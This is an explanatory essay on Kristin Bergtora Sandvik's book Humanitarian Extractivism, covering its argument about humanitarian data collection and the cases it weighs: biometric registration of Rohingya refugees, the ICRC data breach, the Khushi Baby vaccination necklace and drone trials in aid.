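# Kristin Bergtora Sandvik's Humanitarian Extractivism: the argument, the cases and the reception

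## What the book claims

*Humanitarian Extractivism* (2023), by the Norwegian legal scholar Kristin Bergtora Sandvik, is a book about digital tools in humanitarian aid and the data that aid organisations collect with them. Sandvik argues that people in crisis increasingly have to hand over data about themselves to get help. States, companies and the aid organisations then gain power from the data, while the people who supplied it carry the risk. Sandvik calls this humanitarian extractivism, borrowing "extractivism" from a Latin American critique of mining and oil.

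### Aid and its digital tools

Humanitarian aid is the food, water, shelter, medical care and protection that organisations bring to people in wars and disasters. United Nations agencies provide much of it. UNHCR looks after refugees, the World Food Programme hands out food and cash, UNICEF works for children, and an office called OCHA coordinates the work. The Red Cross is another large provider, and its International Committee (the ICRC) works mainly in armed conflicts. Charities also provide aid, from big ones like the Norwegian Refugee Council to small local groups.

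Most of these organisations say they follow four principles: humanity (relieve suffering wherever it is), impartiality (help according to need alone), neutrality (take no side) and independence (serve nobody else's political or military aims). They also speak of "do no harm", meaning that aid should not leave people worse off. A list of refugees' names and fingerprints can put several of these principles at risk if a hostile government gets hold of it.

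Agencies still had practical reasons to go digital. Some places are too dangerous for their staff, donors want to know where the money went, and people sometimes register twice. In her earlier essay *Humanitarian Wearables and the Future of Aid in the Global Data Economy* (2020), Sandvik lists the methods UNHCR has tried to prevent double registration: stamps, wristbands, photographs, fingerprints and other biometrics (body measurements that identify a person, such as iris scans). Few agencies can build such systems themselves. Krishnan (2023) points out that they therefore turn to outside partners, mostly companies and universities in the global north.

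A 2013 OCHA report also predicted that technology would shift power away from capitals and headquarters and towards the people whom agencies assist. Seven years later, Sandvik concluded that this had not quite happened, and the book is largely about where the power went instead.

Sandvik uses two terms for the change. Digitalisation is the growing use of data and digital tools to run and automate aid. Datafication means putting information, processes or whole systems into a mathematical form that machines can read. For example, an agency digitalises a food queue when it gives the clerk a tablet in place of a paper list, and datafies the people in the queue when it records each person's name, iris code, family size and category of need as a row of data.

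### The author and the book

Sandvik is a professor in the Department of Criminology and Sociology of Law at the University of Oslo. According to her profile at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), she took a doctorate in law at Harvard in 2008, directed the Norwegian Centre for Humanitarian Studies from 2012 to 2016, and worked at PRIO from 2009 to 2025. She describes herself as an insider and "critical friend" of the aid sector. The launch fitted that description, since PRIO put her on a panel with people from the Norwegian Red Cross and the Norwegian Refugee Council.

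Manchester University Press published the paperback of *Humanitarian extractivism* on 10 October 2023. It has 168 pages and is part of the series Humanitarianism: Key Debates and New Approaches.

- The introduction presents extraction as a central and poorly understood part of aid's digital transformation.
- Chapter 1 describes the digital body, the set of records that stands in for a person in aid systems.
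- Chapter 2 goes back to the cyberattack on the ICRC that came to light in 2022 and asks what happens when a few databases hold data on many endangered people.
- Chapter 3 is about aid workers, and how tools for running projects from a distance change who has power and who runs risks.
- Chapter 4 takes apart a UNICEF design contest for wearable devices, held in 2015, as a case of partnership with companies.
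- Chapter 5 covers the early use of drones in aid.
- Chapter 6 turns to everyday ethics in innovation labs, which a disaster-preparedness programme ran between 2017 and 2019, as Düchting mentions in a short notice of the book.

### The argument in four steps

*Humanitarian extractivism* starts from the claim that in conflict zones and fragile states, giving data about one's body is "increasingly a precondition" for receiving aid, according to the publisher's description. The announcement of the book launch made a stronger claim, that digital identities are now a prerequisite. The publisher's wording is safer, since plenty of aid still reaches people without an iris scan.

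Next, the agencies store the data and share them. UNHCR's PRIMES, for example, can exchange records with other agencies' systems and with state registries.

Others then use the data for purposes that the publisher's description sorts into monetary, experimental and political. The fourth step is that the people whose data is recorded remain at risk. Hackers break in, staff make mistakes and systems fail. Any of these can harm a person's physical body as well as their digital one, and an agency that set out to protect people may have exposed them to that harm.

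The three winners gain different things. States learn who is on their territory, which UNHCR gives as one purpose of registration. Aid agencies need a government's permission to work in a country, so the government can ask for data in return. The agencies gain a check on fraud, figures to show their donors and a way to manage work in places their staff cannot reach. Sandvik deserves credit for counting them among the winners, given how closely she works with them.

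It is less clear what companies gain. Monash Lens' *Rethinking digital humanitarianism* lists publicity, new sources of data, new markets and a place to test products, and gives the example of IrisGuard, an iris-recognition firm that works in both aid and border security. These gains are plausible, and companies could make them without selling refugees' data. There is less support for the claim that companies profit directly from data. Ahearn (2025), in *Datafication & Dividuals*, writes of unforeseen profits for technology firms, but the works cited for this point study the data economy in general, not aid contracts.

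The single label also tends to obscure differences in purpose. In Sandvik's broad sense, extraction includes both an agency scanning irises so that nobody collects two rations and a firm running the same scanner in the hope of a border contract. Anyone who thinks motive matters will want to distinguish these cases, though the difference may seem small to someone who considers only who bears the risk.

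### From mining to data

The Spanish word *extractivismo* appeared in the 1970s as a term for the mining and oil export industries, as Durante, Kröger and LaFleur recount in Shapiro and McNeish's *Our Extractive Age* (2021). One widely used definition, by Eduardo Gudynas, covers only natural resources taken in large volumes or at high intensity, with at least half exported raw or barely processed.

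"Extractivism" became a term of political critique during the commodity boom and the left-wing governments that accompanied it. In *Extractivism and Extractivismo*, Riofrancos (2020) credits this to indigenous and environmental activists and the intellectuals around them, who criticized both capitalist and socialist governments for depending on resource extraction. They also objected that mines form enclaves, whose wealth goes elsewhere while nearby communities live with the damage.

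Other writers then applied the word to finance, cities, wind farms and data. For Jathan Sadowski, companies extract data when they take it "without meaningful consent and fair compensation". Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias went further with the idea of data colonialism, in which companies appropriate human life as data much as empires once appropriated land. Chagnon, Hagolani-Albov and Hokkanen report in *Extractivism at Your Fingertips* that Couldry and Mejias compare a website's terms of service to the Requerimiento, a declaration that Spanish conquistadors read out to people who could not understand it, demanding that they accept colonial rule or face violence.

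Sandvik was using this vocabulary well before the book. Her 2020 essay starts from data colonialism and predicts that data will eventually become the real product of wearable devices. Another piece, *Perpetuating data colonialism through digital humanitarian technologies*, warns that aid recipients may produce commercial data under the pretext of a gift. Sandvik then gave a talk, which PRIO lists as "Towards an extractive humanitarianism", on a panel that IFSH's *The Politics of Digital Humanitarianism* (2021) announced for 25 June of that year.

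Martina Tazzioli, who studies migration, used the term "extractive humanitarianism" that December in e-flux's *Technologies of Control and Infrastructures of Redistribution*. Tazzioli emphasises the unpaid labour of asylum seekers, who answer surveys and give feedback on apps.

### How far the comparison holds

Some people who study mining dislike this spread. Chagnon and colleagues report Gudynas's objection that a concept stretched beyond natural resources loses its power to describe and analyse, which hurts the search for alternatives. Riofrancos is friendlier to the wider use but remarks that nearly anything can now count as extracted. Bridge (2023) opens *Extractive Orientations* by asking whether the idea of extraction is itself "all mined out".

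The wider sense of "extractivism" is hard to apply to aid. Durante and colleagues define extractivism as a way of thinking and a set of practices that aim to maximize benefit through extraction and that bring violence and destruction. A nurse who records an infant's vaccinations is not doing that, whatever later happens to the record. Chagnon and colleagues would answer that the logic of the whole system matters more than the particular resource. But their examples are mostly phones, social media and online shopping, and extending their point to a refugee camp takes a further argument.

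The most obvious difference is that ore runs out. A company can dig up a tonne of copper ore only once, but an agency can copy a refugee's fingerprint repeatedly without using it up, and the refugee still has it. Data also gains value differently. Chagnon and colleagues note that a single piece of data is worth almost nothing and that its value grows as someone combines it with others. So one refugee has probably not lost anything that would have sold for much, and "fair compensation", if that means a payment for each record, would come to very little.

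The refugee does lose control of their data. Once a second organisation has a copy, the refugee has no sure way to get it back, and an iris can't be replaced like a password. The refugee also loses some privacy, because aid records can include family ties and legal status as well as names.

The worst loss may come later, because data can outlast the emergency by decades and the people with access to them change. *Lost in digital translation*, an article on humanitarian principles in the digital age, warns that others can use the data behind relief work for surveillance, exposing people at risk to targeting or persecution. The ease of copying, which made data look harmless compared with ore, adds to this danger, and a database doesn't run out as a mine does.

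The mining comparison therefore works better for pollution than for depletion. Mining and humanitarian extraction can both benefit people far away while the damage stays with the people at the source, and that damage may take years to show.

A defender of digital aid could reply that mining enclaves give locals next to nothing, while people who register for aid get food, a vaccine or news of a missing child. Monash Lens, though critical of the companies, grants that digital tools can speed up distribution and reunite families. This is a good argument that the benefits outweigh the harms overall, but a weaker defence of exchanging aid for data. Under the principle of impartiality, people should get aid because they need it, and an agency that treats a ration as a fair exchange for a fingerprint has abandoned that principle.

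### Consent under need

Chagnon and colleagues consider the lack of any meaningful agreement a hallmark of data extractivism. App users must accept the terms or do without the app, which is usually a nuisance. For a family in a camp, refusing could mean going without food, and in that case their signature on a consent form is poor evidence of what they want.

Tazzioli's *Extractive humanitarianism* comes closest to showing this pressure at work. Between 2017 and 2020 she interviewed UNHCR employees, local charities, ministry officials and asylum seekers in Athens and on Lesbos, and read UNHCR's documents on Jordan and Lebanon. She describes a promise that people who take part will benefit, mixed with a fear that those who stay away will suffer for it. Her cases are feedback, surveys and "voluntary" tasks, all of which people may formally decline. If they feel unable to refuse these, they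 probably feel even less able to refuse at a registration desk, though her interviews do not test that directly.

One response is to drop the condition. An article in Forced Migration Review calls it paternalistic to suppose that people must identify themselves before they get a service. Sandvik's 2020 essay fairly reports the agencies' answer. In UNHCR's view, wristbands stopped people from registering repeatedly and gave everyone better access to food. When supplies are fixed, giving one family a second ration leaves another family without one. That justifies some kind of register, but it does not obviously justify an iris scan, a copy for the government, or keeping the file for thirty years.

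Refusing data collection can work when people have political backing. In Ukraine, civil society groups and the government turned down biometric registration during the war, and aid recipients have asked agencies to delete their data. Refugees who have fled their own government rarely have anyone to refuse on their behalf. A consent form does little to justify collecting their data, so an agency has to show that it could not deliver the aid without the data and that nobody will use the data for anything else.

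## How registration creates a digital body and concentrates risk

Sandvik's argument depends on the digital body. In an earlier OpenGlobalRights article, *Protecting children's digital bodies through rights*, she stresses how little say people in crisis have over theirs. In an ordinary case, a clerk who has never met a family checks a screen to decide whether they can collect food. If the screen is wrong, the family may be turned away even though they are entitled to it.

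### Four elements

In the book, the digital body has a legal, a legible, a relational and a vulnerable element.

The legal element is the status that a record gives someone. Bangladesh hosts about a million Rohingya, a mostly Muslim people whom Myanmar effectively denies citizenship. Since January 2025, the government and UNHCR have taken newcomers' biometrics and given each family an assistance card. Cardholders get the same aid as other refugees in the camps, but UNHCR noted that summer that they do not get individual refugee identity documents. By the end of October, 136,518 people had been registered this way, according to ReliefWeb.

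A person is legible when officials can tell whether they are, for example, a foreigner, a citizen with papers, or a citizen whose own state won't recognise them. Officials can also misclassify people. Prothom Alo's *Bangladeshi Mizanur faces passport complications after registering at refugee camp for relief* describes a 21-year-old Bangladeshi whose father had put the whole family on the refugee list to get relief. When the son applied for a passport in July 2026, his fingerprints matched a record in the Rohingya database, and the passport office turned him away although he had a national identity card.

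The relational element covers ties to other people. DNA can establish these ties, but the record is usually a list of who belongs to the household. A caseworker can use that list to return a lost child to her mother, but someone hunting the mother could also use it.

The vulnerable element puts a person in a group that needs special care, such as children. Sandvik's article describes a UNHCR official who tweeted a photograph of an Iraqi refugee girl holding a sheet of paper with her personal data, including her family's composition and location. The tweet exposed this data without any hacking. The official explained that the picture was six years old.

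### From an iris scan to a bag of food

Suppose a woman reaches a camp with her six-year-old son. The steps below combine UNHCR's and the World Food Programme's own accounts of their systems, and details vary between countries.

At the registration desk, a clerk types in a refugee's name, birth date, ethnicity, family, address, languages, work experience and any disability, then photographs her and scans her ten fingers and both irises. UNHCR's *Privacy Notice* for refugees in Bangladesh lists roughly the same data. Her son gives his biometrics too, because UNHCR takes them from the age of five. She gains some protection against arrest and forced return, and the government learns who is on its territory. But the clerk may make a mistake, or the refugee may not dare to refuse.

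The record then enters PRIMES, UNHCR's set of connected tools. As UNHCR's *Planning and Preparing Registration and Identity Management Systems* explains, a program called proGres holds her case file, and another called BIMS stores her fingerprints and iris scans in a central database. BIMS compares them with the records from every UNHCR site that uses it, so UNHCR can catch someone who registers twice under different names, even in different countries. The woman can also prove who she is if she loses her papers. But a false match or a data breach can affect her wherever she goes.

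WFP handles the food and uses a system called SCOPE. WFP's *Introduction* to SCOPE lists registering people, removing duplicates and transferring aid among its uses. If WFP and UNHCR have a data-sharing arrangement, they can match their lists through a UNHCR exchange tool, but they don't necessarily exchange iris scans. In Bangladesh, UNHCR lets partners check a person's identity against its database but says it won't transfer the biometrics to them, which is a real safeguard.

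Matching means that WFP does not have to register the woman again and she does not have to queue again, but it can also carry an error about her household into both systems. WFP (2019) lists the ability to link one registration to many programmes over time as a benefit of SCOPE, although the woman agreed to the first of those programmes at most.

At the distribution point she looks into a scanner. UNHCR's distribution tool checks the scan against BIMS, staff hand over the food, and the tool records who collected what. By 2018 UNHCR was using biometrics for food distribution at more than 100 sites in eight countries, according to Biometric Update's *UNHCR update shows progress toward biometric refugee registration commitment*. The agencies get detailed records for their donors, and the woman gets a faster queue and a ration that nobody else can easily claim in her name. If the scanner fails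 or someone has suspended her record, she may go home without food.

UNHCR keeps the woman's record after the meal. Under its notice, the agency holds data as long as a person is "of concern" to it and the data are necessary for protection, assistance and finding solutions. The notice gives no number of years. Other aid organisations, the host government and countries that offer resettlement may all receive parts of the record. This sharing helps if the woman wants to resettle in Canada, but it could hurt her if the host government comes into conflict with her people.

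In a 2023 post on UNHCR's website, Haberkorn wrote that the agency had almost 12 million biometric records and that more than 90 of its country operations treated biometrics as an integral part of registration. The total had been 7.2 million in about 2018, according to Biometric Update's *UNHCR reaches 7.2M biometric records but critics express concern*.

UNHCR's *Access to territory, registration and documentation* (2026) reports that governments and UNHCR had individually registered 86% of refugees and asylum seekers across 105 countries in 2025. Registration often included biometrics, but UNHCR's newer figures don't count biometric registrations separately. SCOPE is larger. Biometric Update's *Report weights transparency and privacy of biometrics for Yemen humanitarian aid* puts it at over 50 million people by about 2021, but that number includes people who never gave a fingerprint.

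### Who gave the Rohingya data to whom

The Rohingya case is the best-known example of aid data ending up in the wrong hands. UNHCR shared refugees' biometrics with Bangladesh, which passed them to Myanmar, whose government the refugees had fled. People often leave out Bangladesh's role and say that UNHCR gave the data to Myanmar directly.

UNHCR and Bangladesh signed a data-sharing agreement in January 2018 and began registering refugees together that June. UNHCR collected family details, places of origin, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans, and shared much of this with Bangladesh. Between 2018 and 2021 Bangladesh sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names, with biometric and other data for each person. It did this so that Myanmar could decide whom to take back, and Myanmar accepted about 42,000 people.

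This sequence comes from Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021). UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that it had no role in drawing up the lists, but that those from 2019 onwards contained non-digital versions of data from the joint registration, such as images of thumbprints. So Bangladesh, not UNHCR, gave the data to Myanmar, but UNHCR had collected much of it and knew that Bangladesh might pass it on.

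The dispute is about consent. Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees, and 23 said they had thought the exercise was only a count and a way to get the "Smart Card" they needed for aid. One of these men later noticed a ticked box on his receipt that allowed his data to be shared with Myanmar, though nobody had asked him. The receipt was in English, which only three of the 24 could read. The one refugee who remembered being asked about sharing said he felt unable to say no and still get the card.

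UNHCR replied the same day. Its *Statement on refugee registration and data collection in Bangladesh* (2021) maintained that staff had asked about Myanmar separately and explicitly, in the refugees' languages, and had confirmed each family's consent at least twice. It added that families who refused still got the same aid.

Twenty-four interviews can't show how often staff skipped the question among hundreds of thousands of people, but some of the other evidence doesn't depend on the sample. UNHCR admitted that it had not done the "full-fledged" data protection impact assessment its policy required, though it had done several smaller risk assessments. One of its officials told Reuters in November 2018 that the exercise was "not linked to repatriation" (UNHCR says Reuters left out the context). UNHCR also conceded that a more thorough explanation might have helped in some cases. Even if most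 refugees heard the question, it seems doubtful that most understood what they were agreeing to.

UNHCR said in 2021 that it had found no harm from the data sharing, and Bangladesh had not yet forced anyone in the camps back to Myanmar. But 21 of the refugees interviewed had learned that Myanmar had cleared them for return, and all 21 had gone into hiding in other camps. That ought to count as harm, even without forced returns.

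The consequences of refusing have since become more severe. In 2025 some 300 to 400 families, many of them in the camps since the early 1990s, lost their food aid after they declined to give biometrics. According to The Diplomat's *UNHCR Defends Biometric Enrollment Push for Rohingya Refugees* (2025), UNHCR argued that biometrics prevent fraud, make distribution efficient and keep donors' confidence. UNHCR also said the families could still use health care and schools, but camp residents described clinics turning people away.

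Changes due in 2026 will give more of the Bangladeshi state access to the refugees' data. Seven government bodies, including the home ministry, the passport office and the Election Commission, will be able to consult it through a new database. The commission had wanted access for some time, but UNHCR had still not granted it five months after a March 2025 agreement, as *EC still unable to access 'Rohingya database'* (2025) reports.

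UNHCR's *Frequently Asked Questions on Improved Data Processing Modalities* tells refugees that Bangladesh has promised not to pass the data to Myanmar, and that they may be deregistered and lose aid if they refuse to have their data processed. That warning doesn't strictly contradict what UNHCR said in 2021, which was only about sharing data with Myanmar. But the distinction may not reassure a refugee who is unsure whether it is safe to object.

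### The attack on the Red Cross

The Rohingya data moved under an agreement. In the case behind Sandvik's second chapter, someone stole the data.

Restoring Family Links, a Red Cross and Red Crescent service, looks for people separated from their relatives by war, disaster or migration. On 9 November 2021, intruders got into the servers holding its data. The ICRC discovered the breach ten weeks later, on 18 January 2022. The intruders had reached records from at least 60 national societies on more than 515,000 people, including detainees, missing people and their families.

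A month after the ICRC discovered the attack, its director-general, Mardini, explained in *ICRC cyber-attack* that the attackers had written code to run only on the targeted servers and had disguised themselves as legitimate users. They got in through a weakness that none of the ICRC's defences had detected. The ICRC also admitted that it had failed to install an available security patch in time.

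Family tracing continued at a minimal level, with staff using simple spreadsheets. Red Cross workers told affected people about the break-in by phone, by letter and sometimes by travelling to remote villages. The ICRC immediately changed some of its processes and tools, sped up security work it had already planned, and called on states and armed groups to treat humanitarian data as off limits. It deserves some credit for being more frank about the break-in than most organisations are.

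A larger breach followed in Gaza on 14 May 2026, when someone got into WFP's self-registration app and exposed names, identity numbers, phone numbers and locations for about 600,000 households, according to UpGuard's *World Food Programme data breach exposes sensitive data of 600,000 households* (2026). A list of people's locations is dangerous in a war zone, even without biometrics.

### Centralisation of vulnerability

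Sandvik calls this pattern the "centralisation of vulnerability", and PRIO blamed "enormous databases" for it when announcing the book launch. The claim needs some care, because scattered records aren't safe either. A paper list in a camp office can burn, or a soldier can take it.

In a hypothetical example, a hundred offices each hold 5,000 records, and each has a 2% chance of losing them in a given year, so an average of 10,000 records are lost annually. If all 500,000 records are instead held in one well-guarded database with a 1% annual chance of a breach, the average loss falls to 5,000. Centralising makes people safer by this measure, but a single breach now affects all 500,000 records at once.

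The 1% may also rise, because a bigger collection attracts better attackers and each connection to another system gives them one more way in. A government that persecutes a minority can also do far more with a complete list of its members than with a few fragments. So an agency can truthfully report that its security has improved even as the worst possible outcome becomes more harmful, and Sandvik's point is strongest as a claim about that outcome.

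It also explains why she treats aid agencies as both victims and a source of risk. A criminal broke into the ICRC's servers, but the ICRC had decided what to store there and when to install the patch. UNHCR signed the agreement with Bangladesh. Companies that work with the data can add to the risk. *UN moves to renew Palantir deal despite unresolved privacy, governance risks* (Kimery, 2026) reports that a UN audit raised privacy concerns about WFP's deal with the data firm Palantir.

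A bank still owes its customers their money after a robbery, even though it is a victim too. Refugees are in a weaker position than bank customers because they usually couldn't choose another agency, and UN agencies are generally immune from lawsuits in national courts.

### Running aid from a distance

When a place becomes too dangerous, an agency can withdraw its international staff and run the project through local staff, partner organisations and digital tools. In her third chapter, Sandvik argues that this changes whose expertise counts, who holds power and who faces danger.

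SCOPE shows this division of labour. WFP says its partner organisations typically carry out registrations, using laptops or phones that upload the data later. A partner's employee therefore takes the device through checkpoints and faces the families the system has left out. Someone in a safer city sees the totals and can question the employee's work without having been there. Local knowledge that doesn't fit the form, such as which village leader is padding the list, may never reach the person making the decisions.

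The design of these systems can also put the agency's needs first. After WFP paused aid in Ethiopia, it built a SCOPE function for handing out food there. A December 2025 WFP audit found that the rush to resume distributions had cut consultation short, and that the function's requirements had initially centred on the Ethiopian office's operational and assurance needs. The rush was understandable, since people were waiting for food.

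Local authorities care about this power too, as a dispute in Yemen shows. WFP refused to introduce cash aid there unless it could collect iris scans and ten fingerprints, citing the risk of corruption, according to Biometric Update's *World Food Program calls for biometric system to reduce theft*. The Houthis, the armed movement that had taken over state institutions, objected that WFP was breaking national law by controlling the data. Both sides understood that whoever held the database would have a say in who got aid.

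It is harder to say how much of the danger comes from the technology. Local staff did most of the risky fieldwork long before agencies used digital tools. Sandvik is probably right that these tools make it easier for managers to stay away, but without the tools some agencies would have left altogether, and the people they served would have borne that risk instead.

### What registration does for refugees

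UNHCR argues that registration gets people aid, protects them, keeps families together and reduces fraud. The evidence for these claims is uneven, but some of it is good.

People without a digital body also face risks. In July 2026, UNHCR registration stopped in Malaysia during a move to a new system. *Malaysia's refugee registration halt risks 'ultimate disaster' for new arrivals* (Yusof, 2026) quotes an activist who expected raids, and extortion by officials and locals. *Groups warn UNHCR registration freeze could endanger refugees* (Malaysiakini, 2026) reports that Médecins Sans Frontières and Asylum Access wanted safeguards. These warnings are predictions, but their sources have no stake in UNHCR's databases.

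A funding shortage is causing a similar gap elsewhere. UNHCR spent $337 million on registration, documents and access to territory in 2025, when it needed $746 million. Its capacity to register people fell by almost half, and the number of people it helped to register dropped from 2.7 million to 1.9 million. A critique of extraction should also consider the people left unregistered.

The attack on the ICRC is good evidence for the agencies' claim that their databases help families, because tracing suffered when the database went down. But the service kept running on spreadsheets, and it can often match a missing son to his mother by name and birthplace, without an iris scan.

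Biometrics should help most against fraud. In 2018 Uganda checked its refugee population and enrolled 1.1 million people out of an expected 1.4 million, according to Biometric Update's *Government and UNHCR complete huge biometric refugee registration program in Uganda*. A gap that large suggests that the old list was very inaccurate, but not that all 300,000 missing people were fraudulent, since some had presumably moved, died or missed the appointment.

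An iris scan can detect that someone has registered twice, but not whether a person registering for the first time is a refugee. Hundreds of Bangladeshis gave their biometrics and got onto the Rohingya list, some by paying camp leaders or registration staff. By 2026, district authorities had received about 1,000 applications to be removed from the list. Scanners also don't stop people from stealing flour before it reaches the queue or taking it from families on the way home.

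None of this evidence shows what an iris scan adds to a plain register. Human Rights Watch accepts that agencies need some data but asks whether an identity card needs fingerprints and facial images. A useful study would compare biometric checks with good photo cards in similar camps, counting both the people wrongly turned away and the duplicate rations stopped. UNHCR and WFP are best placed to run it.

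## How aid becomes a testing ground for products

UNHCR first tried biometric registration in 2002, on Afghans returning from Pakistan, and made it compulsory for anyone in its repatriation programme. Refugees who refused to be scanned could not get that help, whereas patients can usually refuse to join a drug trial. In *Do no harm*, Sandvik, Jacobsen and McDonald (2017) use UNHCR's biometrics to argue that much of what aid agencies call innovation is experimentation on people in crisis. *Humanitarian Extractivism*, published six years later, returns to the problem in its later chapters.

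### What counts as an experiment

Aid work is always uncertain, so Sandvik and colleagues call it an experiment only when the tool itself is unproven. Giving a well-tested vaccine in a war zone is risky but not an experiment in this sense. Using an untested tool there adds the tool's risks to those of the war. In most industries, a company has to show that a product works, and what harm it might do, before it can sell the product widely. Sandvik and colleagues object that aid technology can spread without passing such a test.

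The harm can fall on the people who receive aid or on the organisation that provides it. The article lists three kinds:

- Distribution of harm: new tools expose some people to more risk than others, and agencies may try things on refugees that nobody would accept elsewhere.
- Resource scarcity: an unproven tool uses up money and staff that could have gone to something that works.
- Legal liability and reputational damage: an agency may break the law, or lose the trust it needs in order to operate.

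A tool can do harm when it malfunctions and also when it works as planned. In Kenyan refugee camps, network failures in a biometric system delayed and sometimes stopped food distributions. The system in the Dadaab camps was also designed to compare refugees' biometrics with those of Kenyan citizens. A match of this kind left the young Bangladeshi on the Rohingya list without a passport.

The article's best example of wasted resources comes from the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa. Aid organisations lobbied for access to phone companies' call records, which show roughly where a phone has been, because they hoped to trace who had infected whom. But Ebola spreads through contact with body fluids, and call records are far too imprecise to show that two people touched. Sandvik and colleagues think the organisations probably obtained the records illegally, but consider the wasted effort a more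 serious harm than the loss of privacy.

That is a strong case against using call records, but not against digital tools in general. In *Unfinished Critique and the Duality of Humanitarian Digital Technologies*, a review essay that covers Sandvik's book, Fast (2026) recalls that many health workers in the same outbreak had no phone credit or stable internet connection. Their missing reports were recorded as "no cases", which slowed the response.

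Sandvik and colleagues put the burden of proof on the agency that wants to try something new. Taken literally, this would rule out nearly every new tool, since it is hard to prove a tool safe before anyone has used it. Medicine deals with this problem by starting small, asking for consent and stopping early if things go wrong. The article's call for "more structured processes" suggests a similar approach. But the taxonomy has no standard for how much evidence is enough, or for how to weigh a small risk to many people against a large benefit to a few, so it is more useful as a list of questions to ask before a trial than as a way to decide whether to hold one.

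### The necklace that became a platform

Khushi Baby, a necklace that stores an infant's vaccination record, was one of the two winners of UNICEF's 2015 Wearables for Good challenge. It started in a Yale University engineering course and launched in 2014 in Udaipur, a rural district in the Indian state of Rajasthan. *Wearables for something good* (Sandvik 2020) follows the project up to 2019.

The team made the original necklace because families lose paper records and clerks copy them wrongly. A chip in the pendant held up to two years of records, which a health worker could read by holding a phone next to it, even without an internet connection. The team showed mothers six designs, and the community chose a pendant on a black thread, which many people in the area believe protects a child from evil.

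In 2017 the team added biometrics, so that opening a record required thumbprints from both the health worker and the mother or other carer. The system also used location and time data to check whether health workers had seen the patients they reported. By 2019 the project's website was offering the platform for HIV and tuberculosis treatment, cash transfers and ration cards, and there were proposals to take it to Myanmar, Nepal, Malawi and Kenya. According to Fast, the book concludes that the necklace grew into "a sophisticated biometric surveillance platform" that covered babies, mothers, families and health workers.

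An annual report lists infant face recognition, a "health wallet" and a model for predicting stillbirths only as things the team hoped to build. Still, these plans show where the project was heading, and the people who chose a black thread in Udaipur had not agreed to a ration card.

### Are the data the product?

Sandvik (2019) argues in *Making Wearables in Aid* that the product of such devices is the data rather than the wearables themselves. This is true in the sense that a vaccination necklace is useful only for the record it holds. But the same is true of a paper vaccination card, which people don't usually call extractive.

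The more worrying sense is that somebody profits from the data, and the Khushi Baby case offers little support for this. The organisation is a registered charity in the United States and a non-profit in India, and *Wearables for something good* doesn't name anyone who bought its data. Sandvik writes that wearing the device could count as unpaid labour if the data have significant commercial value for a company, but the article doesn't show that they do.

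Idemia, a large biometrics company, is a better candidate. It was due to work with Khushi Baby on recognising infants' faces, and could have learned something valuable from the work without selling a record. The infants would then have been test subjects more than a source of data for sale. In 2019 Kenya's parliament banned Idemia for ten years over alleged election-related procurement malpractice, so Khushi Baby, a small charity, also risked its own reputation by association.

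Sandvik calls the whole process "dataveillance", the monitoring of people through their data. The term fits the later platform better than the necklace, which has no battery and can't track a child's movements. It may fit the health workers' situation best, since officials could use the platform to check their attendance and performance. Khushi Baby's reason for this was that it had found health workers underreporting and sometimes inventing data. A mother would presumably want someone to catch a record of a vaccination her baby never received.

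Up to 2019, Khushi Baby reported necklaces for 10,000 patients, 50,000 vaccinations "tracked" and 3,000 mothers "monitored". These figures measure how much people used the system, not whether the necklace improved children's health, and many of the tracked children might have been vaccinated anyway. The project ran two randomised trials, but the invented and missing records also made the data it had meant to use for comparison unreliable. An apparent improvement may therefore only reflect better record-keeping.

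Sandvik acknowledges that her evidence has limits too. She worked mainly from Khushi Baby's own documents and sent the team an earlier version for comments, so the mothers appear mostly as the project described them. Some may have been glad to give a thumbprint in return for a record they couldn't lose, while others may have felt they had no choice because they could have been denied care if they refused.

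### Partners and contracts

UNICEF's contest gave Khushi Baby publicity and prestige, which probably helped it win later prizes and grants. Larger companies bring aid organisations money and expertise and, as Sandvik and colleagues point out, can in return test products on people who usually have no legal recourse. UN immunity makes this exchange more troubling because it protects companies while they test ideas, and the UN agency avoids direct accountability for the development work it leaves to them.

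The book's examples include WFP's deal with Palantir and the use of IrisGuard's iris recognition. All three books that Fast reviews use both to show what can go wrong with private partners. The two companies can also cite their humanitarian work, which may help them win other clients.

The most important safeguard is a contract that bars the company from using the data for any other purpose, with an independent party checking that it complies. The UN audit's privacy concerns are not evidence that Palantir misused anyone's data, and a company's involvement does not by itself make either partnership an experiment. Iris recognition was experimental in 2002, but it is hard to call it experimental after two decades of use.

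### Drones and failing fast

Sandvik (2015), in *African Drone Stories*, argues that people were presenting drones and Africa as solutions to each other's problems. Africa lacked roads, and drones could fly over the gaps. Saving African children would give drone companies the flying hours they lacked because Europe and the United States kept most of their airspace closed to them. It would also give them better publicity for a machine that most people associated with war.

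Some proposals were absurd. During the Ebola outbreak, enthusiasts suggested using drones to carry medicine to remote villages, but there was no cure, and the outbreak was largely urban. The article quotes Timo Luege, who couldn't think of any delivery within a drone's range that a motorbike wouldn't have made more efficiently.

The real trials were small. *Do no harm* describes three by Matternet, an American start-up. In Lesotho, its drones carried blood samples from clinics to hospitals for HIV testing. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, staff spent one week adapting the drones to the area and making sure they could fly safely over crowded neighbourhoods. They held the first official test flight the next week. The Cipher Brief published an article arguing that flights over busy cities with so little preparation would have been illegal in the West. The third trial, in Papua New Guinea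 in 2014, was part of Médecins Sans Frontières' work on drug-resistant tuberculosis. The drones saved time and local people seemed to support them, but two of the six prototypes were lost and none could fly further than 28 kilometres.

Technology companies like to say that they should "fail fast", meaning try many things and quickly drop whatever doesn't work. Investors lose money when an app fails, but a patient may wait longer for treatment if a drone loses a blood sample, and a stranger may end up with the sample. Sandvik and colleagues object that the people who cause such failures are far away from the people who are harmed by them. They accept that people can learn from failures, and criticize only those that more care would have prevented.

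The argument is reasonable, but the drone trials are weak evidence for it. The article lists ways in which cargo drones could hurt people but doesn't report that any did. The known loss in Papua New Guinea was two aircraft. *African Drone Stories* has a better example, involving UN peacekeepers in Congo. Eight months after one of their drones crashed, they still hadn't collected the debris, and they were very late in compensating the farmers whose fields it had destroyed.

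### Was African airspace really open?

In *Making space for drones*, Lockhart, While and colleagues cite Sandvik's 2015 article and reject the idea that Africa is an unregulated testbed. In 2018 they interviewed 30 people in Tanzania and Rwanda, including drone operators, officials and airspace regulators, and concluded that African countries were no more or less permissive than others.

Tanzania tightened its rules in 2017. Drones had to stay below 400 feet and away from populous areas, and operators needed special permission to fly them out of sight. A plan for the American company Zipline to make medical deliveries there failed. Rwanda had stricter rules on ownership, and anyone who flew a drone without authorisation risked having it shot down.

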